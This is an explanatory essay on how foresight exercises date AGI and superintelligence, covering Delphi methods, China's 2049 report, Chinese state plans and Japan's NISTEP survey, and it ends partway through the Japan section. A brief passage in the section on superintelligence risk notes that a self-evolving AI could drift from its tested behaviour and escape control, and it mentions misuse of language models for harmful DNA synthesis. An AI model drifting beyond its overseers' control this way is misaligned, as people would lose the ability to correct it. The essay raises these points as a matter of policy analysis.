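# When governments and academics expect AGI and superintelligence: long-range foresight exercises compared

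## What a foresight exercise is and what its dates mean

A foresight exercise is an organised study of possible futures, usually ten years or more ahead, that a government, academy or research group carries out to inform policy or research. Japan has run a national one on science and technology roughly every five years since 1969, and Britain, China, South Korea and the United States have their own. Many of these studies now cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some also cover superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at almost every cognitive task. The studies often give a year for AGI or ASI, but these years are hard to compare because the studies define AGI differently and reach their dates by different methods, and some of the years are not predictions.

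### Forecasts, scenarios, plans and visions

The date in "AGI in 2045" means different things in a forecast, a scenario, a government plan and a vision. In a forecast, it means the author thinks AGI will probably exist by then, and the author should be able to give a probability. In a scenario, the author works out what a world with AGI in 2045 might look like, perhaps alongside a version without it, and claims only that such a world could come about. In a government plan, 2045 is a deadline, which can be a serious commitment even if nobody involved expects to meet it. In a vision, it is when the authors hope to have AGI.

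If 2046 begins without AGI, that counts against a forecast that it would arrive by then, though only mildly if the forecast gave it a 55% chance. A plan to build AGI by then has failed. A scenario in which AGI arrives by then is unaffected, because it can be faulted only for being inconsistent or leaving out something important. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for British officials, says that scenarios "are not plans or predictions of the future". It also distinguishes forecasting from "futures thinking", which allows for the system being studied to change. A forecasting model projects past trends on a fixed view of how that system works, so it becomes less reliable as the system changes.

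The vocabulary has changed. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used "forecasting" for mapping out possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one, which is nearly the reverse of current usage. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) explains that in Japan one word, *yosoku*, long covered both forecasting and foresight.

Real documents also mix forecasting with planning. *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* (Yuan, 2025), a presentation from a Chinese foresight institute, lists "strategic priorities that reflect the will of the state" as one aim of the work. The process turns experts' opinions into something close to a plan. Cuhls, who has worked on German and Japanese surveys, calls it "nonsense" to evaluate foresight by whether its predictions came true, because a government that reads an unwelcome forecast and changes course has used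 it well. That is fair, but readers have less reason to rely on the dates as forecasts if nobody intends to check them.

### Delphi surveys

In a Delphi survey, researchers question the same experts at least twice and show them the group's earlier answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer developed the technique in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, according to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which experts' estimates of bomb requirements converged from round to round, according to results reproduced in the online guide Sustainability Methods. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the technique: anonymous answers, feedback in controlled rounds, and a statistical summary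 of the group's opinion.

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study shows how a date comes out of this. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire; 42 of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from scientific breakthroughs to war, each received four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel's went as follows:

1. The experts listed inventions that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The researchers merged the replies into 49 items.
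2. For each item, every expert spread probabilities over a series of periods running beyond 2013. From that spread the researchers worked out the year by which the item had, in that expert's opinion, a 50% chance. They then took the median and quartiles of these "50%-years" across the panel.
3. The researchers announced a consensus where they saw one and invited dissent. They sent 17 disputed items back, some with new wording, and asked experts with unusual dates for their reasons.
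4. On the items still in dispute, the panel saw the majority view beside the minority's reasons and answered again.

Two of the disputed items moved like this, with the quartiles in brackets:

| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

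Within a few months, the median date for the drugs moved 67 years earlier. In that time, Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item and the panel's membership had changed slightly. They conjectured that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, and were even less sure what had shifted the medians.

The quartiles measure disagreement between experts. For "reliable weather forecasts" the median was 1975 and the lower quartile 1972, so a quarter of the experts put their even-chance year before 1972. That is different from a 25% chance by 1972. Experts can give similar years while each is very unsure, so there may be a lot of doubt even when the range in a Delphi report is narrow.

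One of the automation panel's questions resembles those in today's AGI surveys. It concerned a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, where "understand" meant only that it could respond to questions printed in English. Gordon and Helmer's composite picture of the year 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

Dalkey found that opinions usually converge over the rounds, but convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) sets out a procedure in which respondents whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them, and moving towards the middle is less work. RAND, which invented Delphi, later published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), in which Sackman judged conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique".

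The method had spread by then. Cuhls recounts that Japan's government essentially imported it from the United States for its first national survey, which it started in 1969 and published in 1971. Japan was catching up with richer economies, and officials wanted a shared long-term vision to guide industry as much as they wanted dates. In 1972 ministries used the results to signal to companies that they should back the fax machine. Experts later judged that about two-thirds of the early surveys' topics had been fully or partly realised, but that figure does not measure whether they were realised on time.

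A modern Delphi does not have to produce dates. The Government Office for Science recommends a version in which 12 to 16 experts rank issues by importance over three rounds. Yuan's Chinese version has two rounds, and its questionnaire covers a technology's importance and China's distance from the leading countries, as well as the time to industrial use.

### Scenarios, roadmaps and backcasting

In a scenario study that follows the British manual, a group lists the forces driving change and charts them by importance and certainty of outcome. It keeps the important, uncertain ones and condenses them into two independent axes, which cross to give four worlds. The group then writes a description of life in each world and names the worlds without showing a preference. Officials can test a policy against each world to see where it would fail. The technique is roughly as old as Delphi. Time's *The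 Futurists*, an essay from the profession's early years, described the defence expert Herman Kahn's "scenario writing" alongside RAND's panels.

For a study of British society in 2050, the Government Office for Science built scenarios by combining different levels of growth and technical progress with different levels of social cohesion and trust in institutions. One scenario was called "Slow Lane Society". Organisers choose a time horizon, in this case 2050, when they define the question and before anyone has described a future, so a scenario's date doesn't indicate when its events are likely to happen.

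A roadmap also starts with a goal. Planners work forward from the present toward it, listing dated actions and outside events, then look for gaps and dependencies, such as a law that has to pass before a service can open. The British government's 2022 roadmap for self-driving vehicles had parallel strands for safety, legislation and commercial use, and its timeline ended in 2025 with services ready for investment.

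In backcasting, by contrast, a group describes the future it prefers and builds a timeline backwards to today, noting which changes it can and cannot control. The Government Office for Science recommends it to counter "present bias", the tendency to favour immediate gains over long-term ones. The intermediate dates in both methods are conditional on the goal. If a backcast from AGI in 2045 requires household robots by 2035, that is not evidence that the robots will exist by then or that AGI will follow.

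### What counts as AGI

Each exercise has its own definition of AGI, and the choice of definition can move the date by years or decades. In 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and a "general" one in November 2030. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the stricter criteria for a "general" system include an adversarial Turing test, in which a person tries to expose the machine, and robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. Late in the year, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was April 2030.

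*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports a far wider gap within a single survey. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difference in targets, because they take full automation to require economic deployment as well as capability. But jobs consist of tasks, and 69 years is a long time for deployment to take. Some of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, and Sarma and colleagues also list the gap among the survey's framing effects.

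People use "AGI by such a year" to refer to three separate events: the capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; products and workplaces adopt it; or society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Japan's surveys include a similar distinction, with one date for when a technology first works anywhere and another for when it is used in Japan.

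Other authors replace the single threshold with a series of levels, often L1 to L5, each more capable or more independent than the one below. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" includes a scale of autonomy, and a Chinese report on 2049 has five levels of its own. Levels give forecasters intermediate steps to date. But the numbers only rank the levels, so the step from L3 to L4 may take far longer than the step from L2 to L3, and an L4 on one scale may not be equivalent to an L4 on another. Real systems also fit these levels badly because their abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 test across ten cognitive domains on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with critical weaknesses in long-term memory. Anyone assigning such a system a level has to decide whether to judge it by its best, average or worst domain.

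For ASI, forecasters sometimes estimate how long after AGI it will arrive instead of naming a calendar year. Metaculus users put the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence at 28 months, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. Any calendar date for ASI calculated this way includes the uncertainty in both the AGI date and the gap.

### One belief, three timelines

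If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070, her median date is 2045, when the chance reaches 50%.

Three readers can take different dates for "the timeline" from one forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070. A journalist writes "Expert expects AGI in 2045", although the forecaster holds only that AGI is as likely to come by that year as after it or never. A planner designing a pension scheme that has to work until 2070 reports the 75% chance that AGI arrives by then, and needs a design that also works if AGI comes later or not at all. A risk analyst reports 2030, because a 10% chance within a few years is high for an event with very large consequences, and precautions may take that long to prepare. None of the three has misread the forecast, but the headline leaves out the most. A second forecaster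 who gave 1% by 2030 and 99% by 2060 could have the same median, and the journalist would write the same headline.

Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. By that reasoning, the 10% and 75% figures deserve as much attention as the median.

Her median will also move later if AGI simply doesn't arrive. Suppose 2045 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else. Half of her original probability is left, and half of that lies between 2045 and 2070, so her new median is 2070. She may seem to be postponing her forecast, but she has only ruled out the years that have passed. Sarma and colleagues mention an old finding, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. Some of that pattern could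 arise in this way without any bias.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a probability distribution over dates, from a panel that answered in April and May 2026. It uses a strict definition, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

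The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but leaving out the condition makes the date seven or eight years earlier.

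## China: a path to superintelligence by 2049, and official plans that name other goals

On 6 December 2025, at a forum in the south-western city of Tengchong, a group of Chinese scientists, companies and laboratories released *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*, which predicts early AGI prototypes in 2030 and ASI in 2049. It is not government policy, although state media presented it as a national effort. The plans the government has adopted set targets for the AI industry's output and how widely people use AI, but none gives a year for AGI or ASI.

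### The path to ASI and the timelines beside it

The 2049 report consists of ten "visions", each a technology with a timeline, and ten "snapshots" of what those technologies would change in fields such as medicine, schooling and finance. Ma, in *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, goes through the 91-page English edition vision by vision. The first vision takes AI from AGI to ASI in five levels. It relies on "self-evolution", the contributors' term for an AI system improving itself through its own experience. Three of the other visions bear directly on it:

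| | Today | 2030 | 2035 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | L1/L2: agents that work in one field and raise productivity there | L3: early AGI prototypes, at work in core industrial processes | L4: partial self-evolution; employment and the division of labour start to change significantly | L5: ASI |
| General-purpose robots | L1/L2: research institutions are the main buyers; factories are experimenting | L2/L3: robots move beyond narrow tasks and deployment can grow | L3/L4: about 30% of households begin to consider buying one | L5: as common as smartphones, at several thousand yuan |
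| Agent networks | – | More than 200 billion agents worldwide | 6G networks at about 100 gigabits per second | Trillions of agents |
| Quantum computing | – | Quantum machines work alongside supercomputers | Prototype quantum data centres; machine learning starts to become more efficient | Fault-tolerant general-purpose machines become viable |

The contributors define ASI as AI that surpasses the human brain and makes "paradigm-level" discoveries that would take people decades. The lower levels are harder to define because they use different criteria. L1 and L2 describe how narrow today's systems are, L3 depends partly on how far AGI prototypes have entered industry, and L4 depends on whether a system can partly improve itself. A self-improving system that no company used would therefore qualify for L4 but fail part of L3.

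The contributors consider self-evolution essential to AGI, yet their levels place AGI prototypes in 2030 and partial self-evolution only in 2035. The word "prototypes" suggests that the 2030 systems will lack something essential to AGI, in which case "AGI by 2030" is a misleading summary of the report. Otherwise, self-evolution is not essential after all. The report gives no date for finished AGI, only a range between 2030 and 2049.

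The contributors expect progress in each field to help the others. Today's robots lack dexterous hands, a good sense of touch and enough training data. By 2030 the contributors expect practical use of control models that combine vision, touch, language and action. Companies would then deploy more robots, which would collect more data to improve the models, and the better robots would sell in larger numbers. The contributors call this loop a data flywheel and expect its effects to be visible by 2035, when they also expect partial self-evolution. They also expect 200 billion agents in 2030, more than twenty for every person alive.

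Quantum computing is the weakest of these links. The physicist Pan Jianwei told the forum that quantum computing and AI together would make it possible to surpass human intelligence (Sun and Zhao, 2025, *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI*). But in the 2049 report, fault-tolerant quantum computers become viable only in the year ASI is due, so any quantum contribution to reaching ASI would have to come from the less reliable machines of the 2030s and 2040s.

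### Why so much happens in 2049

Several technologies that have little to do with ASI are also expected in 2049. They include flying cars in wide use, which depends mainly on batteries that store far more energy for their weight, and the first commercial fusion plants supplying the grid. These fields face different obstacles, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all overcame them in the same year.

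The organisers chose 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, as their horizon. The intermediate dates also match the official calendar. China's current Five-Year Plan ends in 2030, and the Communist Party aims to have "basically" achieved socialist modernisation by 2035. So ASI in 2049 is best read as ASI by the end of the period studied. The contributors commit more clearly to an order of events, with AGI prototypes first, then partial self-evolution, then ASI.

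The Chinese 2049 report spaces its milestones differently from forecasts, with 19 years between AGI prototypes and superintelligence. Metaculus users expect general AI at about the time the report expects AGI prototypes, but they expect superintelligence little more than two years after weakly general AI. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect slower progress. Their conditional median for a system short of superintelligence is 2050, so by their estimate 2049 would be early for superintelligence.

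*从 AGI 到 ASI* ("From AGI to ASI"), a 2026 discussion note from ShanghaiTech University that draws on work by a Google DeepMind team, gives reasons to expect a long transition. Effective computing power is growing at a compound rate, but data shortages, energy limits and difficulties with abstract thought hold back progress. The note therefore argues that ASI is more likely to come through a series of advances, driven by AI systems themselves, than through one sudden "intelligence explosion". This supports a gradual path like the one in the 2049 report, but not a particular year, because the note also stresses how uncertain any prediction of the trajectory is.

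As Ma describes it, the 2049 report gives one timeline for each technology, without probabilities. It includes no scenario in which AI stalls at L3 or ASI arrives in 2035. The organisers interviewed scientists and held discussions over two years, but they have not published how they turned those conversations into dates. Outsiders can't tell whether the contributors agreed on 2049, chose it as a compromise between 2035 and never, or used it because it was the report's final date.

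Chinese institutions know how to run a more transparent exercise. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用*, set out the method behind a study of engineering to 2040 by the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation. It was a two-round Delphi survey:

1. The organisers drew up 897 candidate technologies from expert workshops, patents, scientific papers and earlier studies.
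2. They invited 7,025 experts, of whom 2,362 answered. For each technology an expert faced twelve questions, covering its importance, China's standing, the date of realisation and the main obstacles. The analysts gave more weight to people who knew the technology well.
3. After revising the list to 922 items, they invited 9,839 experts to a second round, and 2,925 answered.
4. Panels used the answers to select 110 core technologies, 25 with uses across many fields, and 21 that could prove disruptive.

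Respondents expected more than half of the technologies to exist somewhere in the world before 2028, with China usually up to four years behind. The disruptive group includes brain-inspired computing, which Zhou and colleagues think may lead to "super brain" chips and brain-like robots, but their discussion does not mention AGI or ASI. Surveying thousands of engineers about separate, well-defined items is a good way to get documented dates, but it leaves little room for an open-ended subject like superintelligence.

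The Academy also reviewed its previous study, which began in 2015 and looked ahead to 2035. When the new study started six years later, in 2021, reviewers judged that about 17% of the old technologies no longer belonged on the list and about 20% needed changes. The 2049 report looks ahead four times as far as those six years and covers some of the fastest-moving fields.

### Does self-evolution need a body?

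The 2049 report's central technical claim is that AGI requires embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. By Ma's account, the reasoning is that AGI requires self-evolution, and a system can evolve only by exploring on its own and learning from trial and error under uncertainty. Purely digital environments can't provide this, the argument goes, so the system needs a body that lets it feel force and temperature, encounter spatial limits, and respond in real time.

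The argument has some appeal because language models learn from what people have written, and much of what people know about handling objects is never written down. The physical world also provides endless new data, and a robot that misjudges the weight of a cup gets immediate feedback.

Many people in Chinese technology take a similar view. Huawei, whose strategic research institute was a main contributor to the 2049 report, has its own study. *智能世界 2035* ("Intelligent World 2035") also treats engaging with the physical world as necessary for reaching AGI, but puts more stress on how far there is still to go. In a foreword, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis describes AI as still at an early stage, with most applications limited to assistants that answer questions. In his view, AI so far supplies only components, and nobody has yet worked out how to combine them into systems with human-level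 intelligence. He expects much of the value to come from industrial systems such as autonomous transport, smart grids, factories and farms. He is more reserved about how close such systems are than the 2049 report, which has AGI prototypes at work in core industrial processes by 2030.

The city of Wuhan is trying a version of the embodied route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an effort to put AI throughout the city's industry, commerce and public administration. The AI is meant to become more capable by learning from real-world data, rather than relying only on ever larger language models. "Embodied" has a broader sense here than in the 2049 report, since it includes systems such as supply-chain managers that use sensors and affect the real world but don't physically handle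 objects.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against the claim that AGI has to come this way. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain test that Sarma and colleagues cite, and neither model has a body. Yu Qian, chairman of the Chinese self-driving company QCraft, told China Securities Journal (2026) that AI had almost entered the AGI era in the digital world but still drove far worse than people in the physical world. Yu had just widened his company's strategy from driverless cars to "general physical AI", which gives him a commercial reason to call the physical world the next frontier, but not to exaggerate progress in the digital one. If he is right, AI is approaching AGI first in the digital world, where the 2049 report says AGI could not develop.

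The weak step in the argument is its claim that digital environments offer no real trial and error. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Software and mathematics offer similar feedback, because a program passes or fails its tests and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A model can make millions of attempts at such problems far more cheaply than a robot can drop millions of cups. Programming and mathematics are also where AI has advanced fastest in the past two years.

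A defender of the report could reply that games and proofs, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and a clear test of success. That is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, but it doesn't show that self-improvement has to wait for robots. Engineers still organise most of the training in which models learn from their own attempts, so existing systems don't yet fully improve themselves through experience. But this shortcoming may have little to do with lacking a body. GPT-5 is weak at long-term memory, and a system that can't retain what has happened to it will not learn much from experience, whether it runs in a data centre or controls a robot.

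A more modest claim, that AI needs physical data to become good at physical work, is much better supported. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told the Tengchong forum that data for embodied AI was scarce. A speaker at the Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University, said that robots' "cerebellum" had some foundation but that the problems of the "cerebrum" remained unsolved, and that data was sometimes missing altogether. Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the main bottleneck was the lack of a general model of how the physical world behaves. His academy had just released a first version of one. Robots were by then collecting data in factories and warehouses, which is how the flywheel is supposed to start. But Wang Zhongyuan expected large-scale use in homes to take a long time because of safety,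 battery life and the variety of household tasks.

The people building robots disagree about the pace. Wang Xingxing, whose company Unitree sells robots, thought that with 30,000 machines gathering data around the world, robots could perform 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings within two years, by the end of 2027. The 2049 report predicts that robots will only begin to move beyond narrow tasks in 2030, and Wang Zhongyuan's caution about robots in homes is closer to that view.

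Whether AGI needs a body also depends on what AGI has to do. It can match people at cognitive tasks without one, but if it also has to drive or cook in a stranger's kitchen, it needs some kind of body by definition. The contributors expect ASI to make discoveries, and discoveries in medicine or materials require experiments, but an AI system could design those experiments and leave technicians or automated laboratories to run them. The Nobel laureate Konstantin Novoselov described to the forum how AI and robotics together can build materials such as graphene with atomic precision. In such work the AI needs access to results from the physical world, which is a much weaker requirement than having to develop in it.

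A gap of 19 years between the first AGI prototypes and ASI looks reasonable if self-evolution depends on robots, because ASI then can't come much sooner than robots can be built and sold, which is slow. If self-evolution doesn't depend on robots, the main technical reason for such a long gap disappears, and ASI could arrive well before household robots are common.

### Superintelligence as a risk

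Partial self-evolution in 2035 would create a control problem, because a system that keeps changing itself may no longer behave as it did in tests before its release. According to Ma, the 2049 report gives little space to such concerns. It treats ASI, advanced gene editing and the merging of people with machines as plausible long-term developments, with little discussion of whether anyone should pursue them. Its ethical passages cover human dignity, privacy, inclusion and "technology for good", but do not define "good" precisely. The contributors expect AI to amplify human abilities and brain–computer interfaces to link people and AI more closely. They do not discuss pausing or slowing development.

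Some speakers at the forum were more specific. Cui Li, chief development officer of the telecoms company ZTE, called ASI the "ultimate throne" and said that the key challenge in reaching it was to develop a mechanism for self-evolution that is efficient, stable and controllable in its goals, according to Huanqiu's *中兴通讯首席发展官崔丽:由数向实,智启未来* (2025). The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao warned that people could misuse language models to help synthesise harmful DNA, and proposed screening systems that combine biology with cryptography. The 2049 report could have included either problem on its timeline, with a deadline for solving it.

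Yang (2025) led a group of academics from Fudan University in Shanghai and other Chinese institutions who wrote about ASI with more concern for its dangers. They presented their study, *ASI*, subtitled *Minority Report*, in April 2025, seven months before the Tengchong forum. They argued that superintelligence was becoming a pressing practical problem and should no longer be treated as science fiction or a product of existential anxiety. The subtitle reflected their own estimate that only a minority of their colleagues took superintelligence seriously, whereas Ma's summary could leave the impression that Chinese scholars generally accept it.

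A second Fudan study followed in July 2026, for a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"; Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had advisers including academics from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and a specialist from the institute that develops China's electronics standards. In fifteen months the group had moved from arguing that ASI was a real issue to asking how its risks were changing and what to do about them. The group is cautious about the consequences of ASI, but at least as confident as the contributors to the 2049 report that ASI is possible.

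### Who stands behind the 2049 report

CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international arm, wrote that "China unveiled" the 2049 report, and called it the country's first comprehensive effort to outline long-term technological prospects. Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University who presented the report, described it in similar terms. Sidley went further in *Crossed Wires*, published in the South African newspaper *Daily Maverick*, and read the report as a "24-year construction schedule" in which the state sets the goal and the market does the work of reaching it. Sidley relied on summaries because the organisers gave the full text only to attendees.

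CGTN's list of contributors does not support that reading. It names the forum's organising centre, the research institutes of Huawei, Tencent and China Mobile, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the innovation centre of the State Power Investment Corporation. China Mobile and the power company are state-owned, but none of the contributors is a ministry or planning body. Ma advises reading the report "not as an official position" but as the view of one organised group, which fits the evidence better than Sidley's reading of it as a construction schedule.

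According to CAST's *Tengchong Scientists Forum 2025 Opens in Yunnan* (2025), the Yunnan provincial government hosts the forum with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national body for scientific societies, and a vice-chairman of the national legislature's standing committee spoke at the opening. This official backing gives the report some standing, but it doesn't commit anyone to building ASI by 2049. CAST's article translates the report's title as "Technology Foresight & Vision 2049", which describes the contents better than "Tech Predictions".

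China had attempted long-range foresight before the Tengchong report. *History of S&T Foresight in China* (Yuan, 2022) lists six national rounds of technology foresight since the 1980s. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has produced a roadmap to 2050, and CAST itself had already published a vision of science and society in 2049. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the sixth national round, which began in 2018, with a steering group drawn from more than a dozen other ministries, commissions and academies. The results of that round informed the 14th Five-Year Plan, whereas the Tengchong report has no comparable route into policy.

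The 2049 report's contributors also benefit if governments and investors believe its timelines. Huawei and China Mobile build and run networks, and the report predicts that trillions of agents will need 6G and then 7G. The power company's innovation centre helped to write the report, which also predicts that fusion will reach the market. These interests do not make the dates wrong, and companies often know their own fields best, but there is no published record of dissent.

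### What the government has adopted

Three national documents set out China's official AI policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 (translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In August 2025 the State Council issued opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

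| Document | Date | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries; core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan |
| | 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory and a world lead in some fields; 400 billion yuan |
| | 2030 | World's primary centre of AI innovation; more than 1 trillion yuan |
| "AI Plus" opinions | 2027 | New AI devices and agents reach a usage rate above 70% |
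| | 2030 | Usage rate above 90% |
| | 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 2026–2030 | Explore paths to AGI, with no date for reaching it |

The output figures for the 2017 plan come from MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*. OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN* adds a target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries by 2030. Officials can check output and usage without deciding what counts as intelligence. China could meet every figure in the table with narrow systems, which the 2049 report places at L1 and L2. It could also miss its usage target even if a Chinese laboratory built AGI in 2029.

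The 2017 plan set goals for China's rank in the world and the size of its AI industry, while the 2025 AI Plus opinions and much of the Five-Year Plan focus on spreading the use of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizes practical use across the economy over an exclusive focus on frontier research.

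The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in half a sentence. It calls for innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Xinhua, the official news agency, translated this as "artificial general intelligence" in its report on the draft, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If that is right, the AI Plus opinions of the previous summer don't mention AGI.

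Not everyone accepts the translation. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one participant pointed out that the same Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may mean only "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a system that works in many fields without necessarily matching people in all of them. Another replied that the 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan, and that a Five-Year Plan matters more because its priorities usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders. These points can both be true, since the phrase is ambiguous but its inclusion in a Five-Year Plan gives it more authority.

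Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the strongest case that China has ambitions for AGI. The 2017 plan treated more general intelligence as a subject for research, and the paper argues that by 2025 AGI had become an explicit policy goal linked to the country's modernisation targets. The half-sentence in the later Five-Year Plan is consistent with that shift. The word "central" is harder to defend, because the government has set numerical targets for output and usage but has so far asked only for exploration of AGI. None of the three documents makes ASI a goal.

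The Five-Year Plan and the 2049 report overlap more on industry than on AGI. The plan's list of future industries, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in Chinese, includes quantum technology, fusion, brain–computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G. All five appear in the ten visions. The plan's goal is for them to become new sources of economic growth, while the Tengchong group imagines how they might combine to produce ASI. A Chinese robot maker can therefore expect state support whether or not officials believe the embodiment argument.

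The Five-Year Plan "sets out the strategic intentions of the state", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and local governments then turn those intentions into their own plans. The government of Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, published its five-year plan for AI, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, on 31 July 2026. The opening section sets two numerical goals for 2030. The core AI industry should be worth more than 250 billion yuan, and the usage rate for new AI devices and agents should exceed 90%, the same figure as in the AI Plus opinions.

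## Japan and South Korea: surveys of thousands of experts

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the education and science ministry, asks thousands of experts about hundreds of technologies and publishes a forecast date for each. It released the final report of its twelfth national survey on 6 March 2026. One of the survey's 836 topics is close to AGI, while others cover subjects such as flood warnings and battery recycling. Some dates from earlier surveys can now be checked against events. In 2019, respondents expected natural conversation with a computer in 2028, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

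### What NISTEP asked

The twelfth survey ran from 2022 to 2024. It consisted of a scan for early signs of change, workshops on the future people would like, a Delphi survey of experts, and a set of scenarios (Kurogi 2025, *第12回科学技術予測調査*). *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査* (Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi 2025) matches the scan to possible futures, the workshops to desirable ones, and the Delphi to plausible ones. The dates for the 836 topics come from the Delphi.

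Eight subcommittees of about a dozen specialists each drew up the topics, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), a guide to the survey. Seven covered scientific or technical fields, including one for AI and digital services, and the eighth covered social problems that cut across the others. NISTEP invited members of more than 90 academic societies, users of a national database of researchers and its own network of experts to take part. In the first round, from 20 June to 31 July 2024, 6,073 people answered, according to the education ministry's *重要技術領域の設定に基づく研究支援* (2025). NISTEP then showed them the group's results and asked again, and 4,761 of them replied between 19 August and 25 September. The analysis uses only the second-round answers.

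Respondents picked whichever topics they liked, in any field, and answered the same questions on each:

| Question | Choices |
|---|---|
| How well do you know this topic? | High, medium, low |
| How important is it for Japan now? | Five levels from very high to very low, or don't know |
| How does Japan compare with other advanced countries? | The same five levels, or don't know |
| When will it be technically realised somewhere in the world? | Already; by 2030; one of five five-year periods up to 2055; 2056 or later; never; don't know |
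| What should Japan deal with first to get there? | Up to three of ten, such as people, funding, ethics and regulation |
| When will it be socially realised in Japan? | The same periods as for technical realisation |
| What should Japan deal with first to get there? | Up to three of thirteen, such as public acceptance, standards and business models |

NISTEP sets a low bar for technical realisation. A technology reaches it when, for example, researchers can see in the laboratory how to develop it, or when it achieves its intended performance. Social realisation usually means that a product or service has spread in Japan, or that a facility is open for use. For topics that are not technologies, the date is the year in which a law, an ethical code or a new set of values takes hold.

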